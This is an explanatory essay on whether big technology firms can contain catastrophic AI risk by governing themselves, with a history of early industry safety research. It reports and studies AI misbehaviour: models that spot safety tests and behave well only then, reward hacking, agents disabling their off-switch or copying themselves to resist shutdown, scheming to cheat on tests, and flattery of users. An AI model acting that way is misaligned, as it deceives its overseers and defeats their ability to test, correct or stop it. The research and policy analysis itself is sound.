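# Can large technology firms contain the risks of advanced AI by governing themselves?

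## What self-governance means and what it would have to prevent

Self-governance means the rules, teams, boards and controls that a single firm uses to limit its own conduct. It matters a great deal in artificial intelligence because the firms that build the most capable systems also mostly decide how safe those systems must be. A company's own engineers test a new model, and its own managers judge whether the results are good enough to release it. Governments sometimes intervene. In the summer of 2026, the US government twice restricted or delayed access to new models, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounts, but officials improvised both interventions.

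The dispute is over whether self-governance can prevent a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Many familiar complaints about AI companies, such as those over privacy or copyright, concern much smaller harms. A firm could handle all of them badly and still contain catastrophic risk, or the reverse.

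### The firms

The argument concerns five large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia) and four developers that they own, fund or supply (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI). These developers exist largely to build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability of their time. Google owns DeepMind outright, and Meta develops its models in-house. Microsoft and Amazon have their own models but have also invested very large sums in other developers. Nvidia mostly sells the chips that the others use to train their models.

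OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's whole board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the shares after a reorganisation in October 2025, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. By August 2026, Amazon had paid in $50 billion for about 5%, as Zhang (张) reported in *500亿美元投资都完成* (2026). Nvidia took a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to the prospectus, which Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. xAI, by contrast, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which announced the purchase in February 2026, as O'Brien (2026) reported.

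Amazon and Google therefore cannot outvote anyone at Anthropic. Their commercial ties to the company probably matter more than their shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. It also earned about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. OpenAI's financial ties to Microsoft are similarly close. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in Microsoft's accounts that OpenAI brought it $10 billion in a single quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. So when a developer holds back a model, its suppliers and resellers, some of which are also its competitors, lose money too.

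### The harms

Misuse comes first because it requires no exotic assumptions. For example, someone with bad intentions and little laboratory training could ask a model why an experiment with a dangerous pathogen keeps failing, and get a useful answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by more than 30 countries, found that general-purpose models can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot procedures, according to a summary by the law blog Inside Privacy. It also found substantial uncertainty about how much such help raises the real danger, since making a biological weapon involves practical obstacles that advice alone does not remove.

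A criminal group planning a cyber attack could set an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to search a power company's software for flaws and break in. AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the same review. A firm cannot simply remove this skill, because defenders want to use the same agent to find those flaws before attackers do.

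Loss of control is a different kind of harm because it doesn't require a malicious user. For example, an operator might try to stop an AI system partway through a long task, when the system has already copied itself to a machine the stop command can't reach. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) lists systems that resist shutdown among the catastrophic risks and treats the probability of such outcomes as unknown and unquantifiable. The main technical effort to prevent such outcomes is alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

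*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists crime and other misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing current concerns. It treats catastrophic risks as a separate category with potentially far-reaching effects.

### Four arrangements, from least outside force to most

*Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) describes a conventional view in which a government either leaves a business free to follow its own interests or threatens sanctions to align those interests with society's. Most real arrangements lie somewhere between the two. Holding one rule fixed makes them easier to compare. Suppose the rule is that no firm may release a model able to coach a beginner through making a pathogen until the safeguards against that use have passed a test.

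| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own rules (self-governance) | The firm | Its staff and board, and any outsiders it invites | The firm itself |
| An industry body | Member firms together | The body | The body, by publicity, penalties or expulsion |
| Supervised self-regulation | The body or the firms, often with an agency's approval | The body or the firms, with an agency watching | The body first, then the agency |
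| Statutory regulation | A legislature or public agency | The agency | The agency and the courts |

Under self-governance, the rule would normally appear in a frontier safety framework, a firm's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Where no law requires such a policy, it is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that the firm is legally free to drop. The firm may also bring in an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests its models or checks its safety practices. Self-governance is weakest in the last column of the table. A firm can discipline an employee who skips the test, but if the chief executive decides to skip it, only the board can block that decision, though customers and investors may react afterwards.

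Self-regulation is a wider term that covers rules firms in an industry set and apply to themselves, alone or through a shared body. Lawyers often use it only for the shared kind. A text on FindLaw, for example, takes the "self" to mean collective constraint that does not come directly from government. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 schemes in consumer markets, similarly defines it as groups of firms agreeing to act according to a set of rules. A shared body can stop members from undercutting one another on safety, but it has no power over companies that stay out. Those companies avoid the cost of the rules while benefiting from the absence of stricter ones. Members may also fail to comply. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, but a government survey the next year showed that they did not fully follow them.

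Supervised self-regulation leaves most of the regulating to the industry but adds a government agency that can step in and punish firms. In American advertising, for instance, an industry body called the National Advertising Division reviews advertisements and recommends changes. If an advertiser ignores a recommendation, the body can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission, the government's consumer protection agency, which may then act. Financial regulators can go further by requiring firms to join a scheme to hold a licence, and revoking the licence of a firm that breaks the rules. The OECD (2002) describes a closely related arrangement, co-regulation, in which government and industry share the regulatory role, usually through a law that refers to or endorses an industry code.

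Google has proposed a similar arrangement for AI. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, developers would themselves certify to this body that they were in compliance.

Under statutory regulation, the law sets rules and a public authority enforces them, whether or not the firm consents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a version of this for frontier models. The comparison in Axios is with the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency would have the power to block a release from its first day. It would need enough skilled staff to judge a model that the firm's own engineers may only partly understand, which is the usual reason for leaving some of the work to industry.

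Rules can move between these arrangements. An American trade association wrote a toy safety standard in 1976, and in 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission made it mandatory. Outside pressure can also work without anyone using formal powers. In 2010 the American telecommunications regulator proposed rules against unexpectedly large phone bills, then shelved them once the wireless industry agreed to revise its own code, keeping the right to act if companies did not comply. The OECD found that schemes have often started because of the threat of regulation. The White House accord, the voluntary safety agreement that six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also hard to place in a single row of the table.

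### What it would take to contain the risk

Whatever the arrangement, containment has four conditions. Firms must detect a dangerous capability in time, hold the model back when the capability appears, and keep the model secure. Every firm able to build such a model must do all three.

Detection is hard because developers do not design capabilities one at a time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that people often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after deploying it. To prevent misuse, a firm has to know what a model can do before outsiders get access. To prevent loss of control, it has to know sooner, since a model can already act on the firm's own computers while staff are testing it. The tests have also become less reliable. Fattahi reports that models have learned to distinguish safety evaluations from real use, so a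 dangerous model can pass by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

Holding back a model can mean delaying it briefly to improve safeguards, releasing it only to a few trusted users, or never deploying it at all. The last option is the most expensive and is the real test of a firm's rules. Anthropic's purchase commitments to Google and Amazon, for example, come to roughly $27 billion a year if spread evenly, and the company owes that whether or not it has a new model to sell. A firm that holds back may also fall behind its competitors. The resulting pressure on developers to cut precautions is usually called race dynamics, and the same reasoning appears between countries. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month".

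Security mostly means protecting the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals or copies the file and has suitable computers can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. Security also has to guard against a model that acts outside the limits its operators set. Some developers publish their weights, which benefits research and competition. But misuse of these open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, as the sustainable-development institute IISD notes in its account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A firm that publishes weights cannot recall them, so it has to get its testing right before release.

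Every firm must comply, and this is the one condition that no single firm can meet. The OECD concluded that in consumer markets generally, the more serious the possible harm, the more important it is that a scheme covers most of the industry and that members comply. Suppose six firms can build a dangerous model, and each has a 98% chance of getting through a year without a serious lapse. If lapses at different firms are unrelated, the chance that all six get through the year is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. Over five years it is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. These inputs are invented, but with any similar numbers, a serious lapse somewhere in the group is much more likely than a lapse at any given firm.

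In practice, the lapses would be correlated, because firms borrow one another's testing methods. If a shared test misses a capability at one company, it will probably miss it at the others. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) treats this correlated build-up of risk across the sector as a danger alongside misuse and loss of control. It also suggests that strict rules in one country could push development into places with weaker ones, in which case self-governance would have to cover more firms.

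### Why one failure can matter more here than elsewhere

An external cost is harm that a firm's activity does to others and that the firm does not pay for. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, uses the standard example, pollution: an industry left alone pollutes more than the public wants. The usual remedy is to let victims sue, which makes the firm bear the cost and so take more care.

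Liability is a weak remedy for catastrophic risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that liability law has trouble with harms that are diffuse, that are rare and extreme, or that can't be traced through a clear chain of causes. An epidemic that began with a model's advice could easily be all three. There is also a limit to what any company can pay. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price. American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they weigh the benefits of safety rules, so a million deaths would come to over $10 trillion. Once the damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, its owners lose no more money from additional deaths, so their financial incentive for caution stops growing.

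Most industries also learn from their accidents. When the payday lenders broke their standards, the government found out, and there was still time to try something else. A firm that studies its smaller AI failures honestly can improve its controls in the same way. But later improvements cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, a pathogen spreads whether or not anyone finds its source, and people who have permanently lost control of an AI system cannot regain it by writing a better rule.

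## Which firms did safety research on advanced AI between 2014 and 2017

Only a few firms did safety research on advanced AI between 2014 and 2017. Google did this work through its Google Brain research team and its London subsidiary DeepMind, and OpenAI followed after its founding in December 2015. Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta), IBM, Amazon, Apple and Baidu were also investing in AI then, but none of them is known to have built a comparable group.

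Safety research on advanced AI here means work on problems that would matter most in systems more capable and independent than those of the time. That leaves out a lot of worthwhile work, such as keeping medical records private or stopping a hiring program from favouring men. Some work is hard to classify, since a method that keeps a warehouse robot from hitting a wall might also help with a far more powerful system. In those cases, the best guide is usually what the researchers said they were preparing for.

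In 2014 industry did almost no safety research on advanced AI. Two nonprofits, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, did nearly all of it, spending $1.75 million between them, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey by Seb Farquhar. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, published an open letter calling for research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". Three co-founders of DeepMind, a research director at Microsoft and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory signed it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey for the funder Open Philanthropy, lists them but expresses doubt about how many signatories really thought that losing control of AI was a problem worth researching. Signing took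 very little effort, so their firms' later actions are better evidence.

### Google Brain

Google Brain's main contribution was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016), which described five ways a machine-learning system could cause an accident, meaning harm its designers did not intend. The paper did not cover deliberate misuse. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

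"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, which is a negative side effect. The designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything the robot should leave alone. They could instead penalise any change to the room, but then the robot would have a reason to stop people from changing things too. A better version penalises only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can itself cause harm if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

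Reward hacking is different because the robot scores well without doing the job. If it is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, it can switch off its camera or cover the mess with something it can't see through. Scalable oversight concerns cases where people know what they want but can't often check whether the robot is doing it. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but asking everyone in the office about every object would take too long, so it has to learn the right behaviour from occasional checks.

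The other two problems can arise even when the designers have specified the goal correctly. One is safe exploration. A robot that learns by trial and error should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. The other is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. For example, habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

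In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called the problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Amodei and colleagues also avoided discussing superintelligent machines, arguing that extreme scenarios often lead to imprecise speculation. They expected the same problems to grow as systems became more autonomous and operated in more complex environments.

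The paper reviewed earlier work and proposed experiments, but solved none of the five problems. Its value was probably that it made the subject easier for ordinary machine-learning researchers to take up. Earlier in 2016, Karnofsky had complained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the field gave its leading researchers little incentive to engage with such risks. He wrote that some private laboratories had shown informal interest, but that there was little dedicated technical work compared with the number of open questions. Karnofsky had looked harder than most for such work because he ran Open Philanthropy, which was looking for work to fund.

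### DeepMind

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 after agreeing to set up an ethics board, had the largest safety team of any firm. Business Insider reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined the team, and that nobody outside seemed to know when DeepMind had formed it. The team recruited partly from the nonprofits. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Leike was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute.

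One of the team's early results concerned switching off an AI system. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute studied reinforcement learning, in which a system (usually called an agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. They asked whether people could repeatedly interrupt such an agent without teaching it to avoid being interrupted. They presented the work at a conference in New York in 2016 (Pickles, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*).

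*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its job. A more capable agent might learn to disable its shutdown switch.

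In their solution, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own choices, rather than as an outside event like rain. They then show that some learning methods are unaffected by such overrides. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the agent will follow it with the best action available, so the estimate does not fall when an operator forces a worse one. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, so interruptions lower the estimate, though a simple change to the method fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent using Q-learning will eventually behave as well as if it expected no further interruptions.

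One condition of the proof is that the agent keeps exploring its surroundings, which constant interruptions would prevent. The override must therefore sometimes fail when someone presses the button early in training, and it becomes fully reliable only over time, which is a drawback in an emergency stop. The proof also assumes that the designers wrote the right reward.

The following year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turned eight safety problems into small computer games. All eight authors worked at DeepMind, and they wrote that they had chosen the problems with very powerful future agents in mind. In each game, an agent moves around a grid of at most ten squares by ten. In several, it gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. Some games also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, for whether it behaved as its designers wanted.

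In the side-effects game, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, reports that the quick route earns 45 visible points and 35 hidden ones, while the longer route earns 43 of each. An agent that maximizes only its visible reward will therefore trap the box, because doing so earns two more visible points.

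Another game tests whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. In half the rounds, a supervisor is present and punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. Leike and colleagues compared an agent that behaves well only when supervised to the diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

The researchers trained two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each game. Both took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away, and both pushed the box where it could not be moved back. In a game where a robot must cross an island without touching the water, each agent stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Both failed badly when the researchers moved a bridge over lava by one square. In the off-switch game, A2C learned to press a button that disabled its interruption mechanism. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the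 button, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted.

Most of these failures were expected. Leike and colleagues pointed out that neither agent had any way to notice the hidden score, so the games are more useful for testing future methods than for learning something new about existing ones. They also warned that a test suite can reveal problems but can't prove there are none.

Their most useful argument about self-governance concerns incentives. When an agent loses reward by falling into lava, training pushes it to improve, but when it gains reward by exploiting a mistake in how the reward was written, training makes the problem worse. They concluded that badly specified goals should probably have priority in safety research. Something similar may apply to firms. A firm will fix a robot that keeps falling over, because it is hard to sell, but a system that behaves well only when a customer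 or an inspector is looking may still sell well.

### OpenAI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers, who included Amazon's cloud-computing business, committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. The founders thought that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They hoped to solve the problem of self-governance by removing the profit motive, but OpenAI has since taken on outside shareholders.

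OpenAI's founding statement contained no programme of safety research, though it originally mentioned safety in one place. The copy that Conn (2015) published the same day in *OpenAI Announced* includes the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website in 2026 lacks the word "safely". The qualification is important because OpenAI also planned to publish its research and code.

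OpenAI's best-known safety research from this period was a joint project with DeepMind. Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano had both moved to OpenAI by then. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train an agent to do something that people can recognise but can't easily describe in code. For example, almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but it is hard to write a formula for the reward.

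The method works as follows.

1. The agent tries things out in a simulation, more or less at random at first.
2. The software picks two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give points to behaviour so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
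4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's points in place of a hand-written reward.

All of this continues in a loop. As the agent improves, people compare newer clips and the reward model improves as well.

The reward model treats its points as a prediction of what the person will choose. If clip A has a total of R(A) points and clip B has R(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

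P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A has 2 points and B has 1, for instance, the model predicts the person will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the points to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

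| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari video games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most games, but the agent never got past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated two-legged robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
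| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Stayed level much of the time, but changes of scenery confused the agent |

In the robotics tasks and Atari games, people took three to five seconds on average to make a comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours in total for each task. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent to play an Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the American minimum wage, and about $25 in computing. The method partly solved the scalable oversight problem, because a small number of human judgements could guide a large amount of behaviour.

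The evidence was weaker than it looks in the table. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run, and the researchers supplied the comparisons for the backflip and the other new behaviours themselves. The results also depended on when the feedback was given. When the researchers collected all the simulated comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent had optimised that part, so people need to keep checking the agent's behaviour as it changes.

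A deeper limit is that the method depends on people being able to tell which behaviour is better. It may have failed on Qbert because short clips of the game are confusing. This problem would be much more serious with a system whose plans or code no human evaluator could follow.

### Microsoft, Facebook and the other large firms

At Microsoft, interest in advanced AI centred on Eric Horvitz, who directed research there. In 2008 and 2009 he had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main professional society. The panel was sceptical that machines would rapidly improve themselves beyond human control, but thought more research into keeping complex systems predictable would be valuable. Horvitz also signed the 2015 letter. Microsoft did not form a dedicated safety team, though some of its researchers worked on related problems. Several of them helped Zachary Lipton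 develop a way of steering a learning agent away from dangerous situations, which Leike and colleagues cite as one approach to safe exploration.

The research chiefs at Facebook and Baidu openly doubted the need for safety research. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, argued in these years that human-level AI was a long way off and that machines would have no urge to dominate people unless someone built one in. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun had nevertheless signed the open letter, which was broad enough to suit people who cared mainly about ordinary reliability.

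Their doubts had some basis. Even Karnofsky, who wanted much more safety research, accepted that AI capable of transforming society could be more than 100 years away, in which case early work might be useless. But the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, such as a cleaning robot switching off its own camera, don't require a machine with an urge to dominate. Ng's comparison also looks weak on timing, since models were recognising safety tests about a decade later.

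IBM, Amazon and Apple are harder to assess because they said less. IBM employed Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who also advised the Future of Life Institute. Amazon gave money to OpenAI. None of the three is known for research on the safety of advanced AI during these years, although all eventually joined the industry's main joint project.

That project was the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced on 28 September 2016. Horvitz and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman were its first co-chairs (Conn, 2016, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*). Each firm had one seat on a board of ten, and academics and nonprofits would fill the rest (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). The partnership would study the field and recommend good practice, and it did not intend to lobby governments. The founders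 gave an undisclosed sum (Xconomy, *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*). Apple joined in January 2017, and by 2019 there were more than 100 partners (History of Information, *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*).

The partnership did not fill the gap in research on advanced AI. Its published topics included fairness, privacy, transparency and reliability, which mostly concern products already in use. In a statement carried by M+E Connections, Horvitz listed safety last among the important subjects, after ethics, privacy, transparency, bias and inclusiveness. Parloff thought the founders were at least partly trying to calm public fears. The partnership was a weak industry body, since it was to recommend practices but had announced no means of punishing a firm that ignored them.

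### How many people and how much money

The firms' safety teams were tiny. According to AI Impacts, at the end of 2016 DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had between 0.5 and 1.5. Even if that last range applies to each of them separately, the three groups together had at most about seven. At Farquhar's assumed annual cost of $300,000 per researcher, including computing, seven would cost about $2.1 million a year. All these numbers are rough because they come from conversations with researchers and the firms did not confirm them.

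They were nevertheless a large part of a very small field. MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. Worldwide spending on AI safety rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. Many people were willing to do more. GiveWell found that after Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, the institute received more than 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total.

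The growth in corporate spending also overstates how much new work the firms added. Several key researchers moved to DeepMind or OpenAI from universities and nonprofits, where they had earned much less. A researcher who moved could cost roughly ten times as much without getting ten times as much done.

Investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups in 2016, according to provisional figures from AI Impacts. That is more than 700 times what the world spent on AI safety that year, and it excludes the large firms' own research budgets. Microsoft announced a 5,000-person AI group in the same week as the Partnership on AI. Comparing that group with seven safety researchers is a little unfair, since most of its members would have been building products, but it gives a reasonable idea of the priorities.

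Farquhar counted only people who saw their own work as AI safety, so he left out mainstream research on checking and controlling software, some of which may have been relevant. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) covered 45 projects that aimed to build AI able to reason across many domains. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey, corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety, but most of the 45 were not active on it. Baum relied on public information, which probably favours firms with good publicity departments.

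More important for self-governance, all of this work was voluntary. Farquhar wrote in early 2017 that the firms' safety teams might keep growing, but that no firm had publicly committed to this. None of the research papers required a firm to delay or withhold a system.

### What became of the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that Google DeepMind had about 30 technical safety researchers and OpenAI about 15. That is roughly ten times as many as at the end of 2016, though the two surveys may have counted people differently.

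Later papers also use the problems from 2016. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the cleaning robot to explain how an AI assistant could go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents built on language models in DeepMind's grid games. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* does the same and adds versions set in realistic office work, such as moving a database or reviewing a company's compliance. An agent doing this kind of work can irreversibly change a customer's records, whereas one in the grid games might push a box into a corner.

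Learning from human preferences had by far the greatest commercial success. OpenAI adapted it to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of video clips, and used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022. Google also adopted the method, as did Anthropic, which Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found in 2021. A model trained only to predict text often rambles or fails to answer the question. Training on human preferences made models much better at following instructions and at refusing some dangerous requests, so the firms had a strong business reason to pay for it.

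This training also had the same weakness that Christiano and colleagues had found in their experiments with games. The reward model learns what people prefer, which is not always what is true or safe, so a chatbot can score well by flattering its users or sounding confident when it is wrong.

The research on interruption has had much less commercial use, partly for a technical reason. Leike and colleagues noted that policy-gradient methods, which Christiano's team used and developers later applied to language models, are not safely interruptible without modification. The other reason is probably that customers notice better answers every day but hardly ever find out whether a model would resist being switched off.

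## The case for relying on the firms

In 2016 the usual advice to the American government was to leave AI mostly alone. The White House asked for public comments that summer and received 161. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), most respondents thought that sweeping rules for AI were "inadvisable at this time". They wanted agencies to adapt existing rules instead, for example by updating car safety standards for self-driving cars.

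Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) had given similar advice a month earlier. In *Guidelines for the Future*, its panel of 17 researchers warned that misunderstanding and "scare-mongering" could turn people against technologies that might benefit everyone. Both groups wanted oversight to continue. The council expected the aviation and road safety agencies to go on regulating drones and cars, and the panel wanted AI experts at every level of government.

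Seth Baum focused more on winning developers over. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures, such as laws and financial incentives, from intrinsic measures, which encourage developers to want safe designs. Baum thought developers' attitudes mattered at least as much as laws, because they could determine whether a law worked. Laws requiring people to clean up after their dogs succeed with very little enforcement, while a constitutional ban on flag burning might lead people to burn more flags in protest. He suggested building social norms among AI researchers, choosing messengers they respect, describing safety in ways that appeal to them, and attaching a stigma to harmful systems.

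This is a good argument for writing rules that developers can respect, but a weaker one for having no rules. Baum thought that paying attention to developers' motives would make outside measures more successful. His examples also come from outside AI, and the flag example is a guess about a law that doesn't exist. A researcher who cares deeply about safety may still work for a company that has promised its suppliers billions of dollars.

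### Who makes the case in 2026

President Donald Trump made the case for self-governance on the day of the White House accord on AI development, telling reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord includes the sentence "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

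The company leaders are less united than their signatures suggest. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the same day that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. In 2023, OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI published in June 2026.

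Much of the detailed argument comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, and especially from its technology analyst Juan Londoño. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño called the accord a positive step in many ways, though he thought it left questions unanswered. But he also argued for a light-touch law that Trump would be willing to sign, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026).

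The writer Adam Thierer goes further and favours "permissionless innovation", under which the government would enforce existing laws and help industry write voluntary standards (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*). Most other supporters seem to want a different, lighter kind of law, so it matters whether each of their arguments would justify self-regulation permanently or only for a while.

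### Expertise and access

The people who train a frontier model know more about it than anyone else, and they can examine it before outsiders get access. AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future* noted that a small number of large corporations held much of the expertise in AI. It added that an official without such knowledge could refuse a promising product out of caution, or could "simply take the word of industry technologists" and approve something that nobody had tested properly.

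The Cato Institute (2026) discussed a plan in which a private body would evaluate models and a federal agency would make the final decisions. The plan is attractive because the government could protect the public without trying to rebuild the developers' expertise inside an ordinary agency. But Cato doubted, based on the history of the securities industry, that the two roles would stay so clearly divided.

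The government is short of expertise. OpenAI's blueprint relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the testing requirement will be effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

However, a firm that knows how to make a model safe may not have a reason to do it. For example, its engineers may know that a safety test was too easy, while its managers would rather not make it harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules, but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American telecommunications regulator, similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not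 enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

The developers may also not know enough to make their models safe. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws cite reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They conclude that much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers can't reliably stop such behaviour. A regulator who knows less than the researchers could still help, because it takes less knowledge to forbid a release than to make a model safe, just as an inspector can close a bridge without being able to design one.

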